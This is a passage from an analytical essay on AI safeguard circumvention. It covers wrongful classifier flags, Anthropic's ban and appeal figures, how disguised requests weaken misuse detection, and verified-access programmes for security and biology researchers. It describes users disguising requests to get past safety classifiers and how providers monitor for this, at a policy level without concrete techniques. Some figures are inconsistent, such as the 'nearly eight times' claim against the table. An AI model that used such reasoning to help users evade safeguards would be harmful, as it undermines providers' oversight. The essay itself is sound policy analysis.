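The measure is imperfect because some hidden services are harmless and people can also do harm on the ordinary web. The comparison also doesn't show that censorship caused the difference, although the rush to VPNs after China blocked Instagram makes a causal link plausible. The parallel with AI is limited too, because Tor keeps observers from seeing what a particular person is doing, whereas an AI provider usually has the text of a disguised request and the answer.

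### From a wrongful block to a wrongful ban

A security analyst may get into trouble with a provider even if all her questions are permitted. Suppose a classifier mistakes her daily work for an attack, and its flags are ten times as common among misusers as among legitimate users. After five flags, a reviewer who treats each as independent evidence will multiply the odds of misuse by 10⁵, or 100,000. But if the classifier makes the same mistake about her subject every time, the later flags add little evidence to the first, and the correct multiplier is close to 10.

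A legitimate user who has been wrongly flagged for violations may start to disguise her questions. If the provider forbids bypassing its safeguards, this adds a real violation to the mistaken ones. A ban would then be partly justified, even though the policy allowed everything she asked about. If she appeals, she has to explain why she hid a legitimate purpose.

How often this happens is unknown. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* does not list circumvention as a separate reason for bans, and the company's published totals do not break bans down by reason.

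The rules for users with verified access are more specific. Anthropic can remove an organisation that, without separate approval, uses its looser safeguards to serve customers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids members from sharing or selling their access. Both rules cover a form of circumvention in which people use someone else's permission to avoid the ordinary safeguards.

### Bans and appeals

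Anthropic now bans far more accounts than it did a year ago. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reports 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the six months before:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
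| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. Appeals have stayed between about 3% and 5% of bans since mid-2024, but the share that succeed roughly tripled in 2026.

This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more carefully, or that more people with good cases appealed. The growth in bans is also hard to interpret. It may come partly from fake accounts, which Anthropic says people create by the thousand to copy its models' abilities, and partly from growth in the number of users.

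The figures barely constrain the rate of wrongful bans. Anthropic made 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026 if everyone it banned by mistake appealed and won, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones. The true number is probably between the two and well below the second, because someone with a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

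Appeals can help a provider separate legitimate users from misusers if legitimate users have evidence that misusers lack, such as an employer who can confirm their work. Claiming innocence helps little, because anyone can do it. Appeals would be more informative if Anthropic published their success rates for each type of ban. A high success rate for appeals of cybersecurity bans, for example, would suggest that its classifiers were mistaking defenders for attackers.

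A ban review also comes late. The analyst in the example would have benefited more from a way to contest the first mistaken flag, before she had anything to hide.

### Evidence other than the disguise

Providers rarely have to rely on disguise alone. They can also examine the content of answers, the account's history, and patterns across many requests or accounts, so routine circumvention weakens detection without disabling it. Suppose this other evidence is 1,000 times as common among misusers as among legitimate users, and is independent of disguise. If disguise has a likelihood ratio of only 16, the two together would multiply the odds of misuse by 16,000, and about 62% of the users with both would be misusers. With the original ratio of 800, the figure would be 99%.

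Evidence other than circumvention may be weakest for the people whom safeguards block most. A legitimate virologist and someone planning to misuse a virus may ask about the same organism and read the same papers, so the content of their requests is a poor way to tell them apart. Account history helps more, because years of consistent work are hard to fake, but a new student has no such history.

Routine circumvention by legitimate users mostly makes it harder to find clumsy misusers, who leave visible traces and are probably more numerous than skilled attackers. It has less effect on the detection of skilled attackers, who may never have sent anything recognisable as a disguise and so would have been missed anyway by a provider looking for obvious tricks.

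Repeated attempts after a block can help a provider find errors in a classifier. If 300 unrelated nurses rephrase the same blocked question about a drug dose, the classifier is probably wrong to block it. The provider can check a sample of these attempts and narrow the rule. Honest rephrasing is the most useful because it states what the user was trying to do.

Successful circumvention hides the classifier's mistakes from the provider. If a nurse learns to disguise a legitimate question that the classifier would block, the provider's records show an ordinary request and answer. Recorded wrongful blocks fall even though the classifier has not improved, so the provider has less reason to fix it. Newcomers who don't know the disguise are still blocked.

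### Verified access for security work

Verified access replaces some of this guesswork with evidence of who the user is. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer it for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". In October 2026 it introduced three levels of access for people whose work this interrupts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them:

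| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

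Applicants need a paid plan. Individuals prove their identity with a government document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also show evidence of their security work and attest to measures such as background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Some legitimate users cannot qualify for Red Team Access. A freelance penetration tester can't apply as an individual. If she registers a firm, it needs a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability or a similar credential. Without one, the firm must be at least a year old and have two certified testers, which rules out anyone working alone. Testing a client's systems requires further approval.

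A slow approval decision gives a blocked user time to learn a workaround. In the earlier calculation, learning one began to save time overall on the fourth day for a user with two wrongful blocks a day. A decision that took two days would usually arrive before then, but one that took two weeks would not. Someone who has already learned the workaround may keep using it after approval, particularly if the blocks continue. Anthropic warns that approval may not end them, though an email it sent to a customer explains how approved users can report a suspected false positive (Anthropic, 2026).

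In one researcher's case, the system worked roughly as intended. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes a safeguard that interrupted a coding session with no offensive purpose. Similar interruptions had occurred during the hunt for a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. Van de Meer applied for verification the same day, under the older version of the programme, using a blog and public profiles as evidence. Van de Meer still supports the safeguard and writes that its absence would have been more worrying. Someone with a public record of security work who supports the safeguard is especially likely to choose verification over circumvention, so the case is weak evidence about users who lack either that record or that attitude.

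OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It later added further levels and now calls the programme Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for logging in. OpenAI does not offer access in every region or to anyone under 18. Its support staff cannot overrule a refusal or give details of the checks behind it.

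A wrongly refused applicant gets neither an explanation nor a hearing, which is a weak point by the standards of procedural fairness. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that they passed the identity check but were still refused, and that support said it could not escalate the case. They also say Anthropic had approved them instantly. Nobody has confirmed this account, but OpenAI does admit to a technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individuals, apologised and asked them to reapply, without promising to approve them again.

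OpenAI also relaxes its safeguards only partly for approved users at its lower access level, Daybreak Blue. They get fewer refusals on two of its GPT-6 models, but its Astra model keeps the standard safeguards for them.

### Privacy and impersonation

Verified users give up some privacy because they identify themselves and Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data to look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Some organisations are exempt from the data requirement, and Anthropic is developing a system that lets business customers store the data themselves. Individuals still face the trade, and some will probably refuse it, as some British adults refused age checks.

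However, monitoring makes the looser safeguards less risky. If a verified tester begins to attack systems outside her contract, the provider has her name and a record of what she did, both of which it would lack if she had sent disguised requests from an anonymous account.

Verified accounts are also worth stealing, because a thief gets a model that refuses less. This is a good reason for the physical keys and other login rules, although they add to the burden on honest applicants. Identity checks make it expensive to create thousands of fake accounts, but they don't reveal what a person intends to do. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

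### Access for biologists

Verification is less developed in biology, one of the fields where wrongful blocks are most common. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a set of questions for testing refusals in biology, recommends that developers always refuse requests for the most dangerous material, open a middle category to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and leave the rest open to everyone. It noted in July 2026 that neighbouring fields had checks based on institutional affiliation, but that nobody had systematically introduced them for AI and biosecurity.

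In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, the model its life-science programme covers, only to a set of US organisations. The company was working with the government to admit others, including partners abroad. A virologist in Kenya could not have used the model then, even with excellent credentials.

OpenAI restricts its equivalent to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. It considers their biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects. Such programmes suit a large pharmaceutical company better than a small university laboratory.

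Deciding who deserves access is difficult. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers, calls for principled criteria for sorting users into access levels and for testing those criteria on real applicants. Affiliation is easy to check, but relying on it favours people who already belong to established institutions.

### How much verification could restore

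In the opening example, 5% of legitimate users disguised requests and the likelihood ratio was 16. If four in five of them got verified access and stopped disguising requests, the ratio would rise to 80 and precision to about 0.8%, the same as if they had left, except that the provider could still see what they were doing. Returning to the original ratio of 800 would require 98% of them to stop, so it matters a good deal if verification excludes or delays even a small minority.

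Verification can also raise the share of misusers among the users who remain unverified. Suppose 10,000 legitimate security workers and 10 misusers ask similar questions, so about 0.1% of the group are misusers. If 8,000 of the legitimate workers become verified and none of the misusers do, the share among the unverified rises to about 0.5%. The provider then has a reason to treat unverified users more strictly, although many may be students, freelancers or residents of excluded countries.

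The published results concern what vetted organisations achieved with the models. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters story, reports that participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations, found more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that this had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Judging whether verification separates legitimate users from misusers would require figures on wrongful refusals of applicants, misuse by approved users, and circumvention before and after approval. Neither company appears to have published any of these.

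Anthropic could use its backlog of Red Team applications to test whether verified access reduces circumvention. Some organisations will get a decision weeks before similar ones that applied at the same time. If access has this effect, staff at the approved organisations should disguise fewer requests than staff at those still waiting. Anthropic would have to exclude applications it delayed because the applicant looked suspicious, since those organisations might behave differently anyway.
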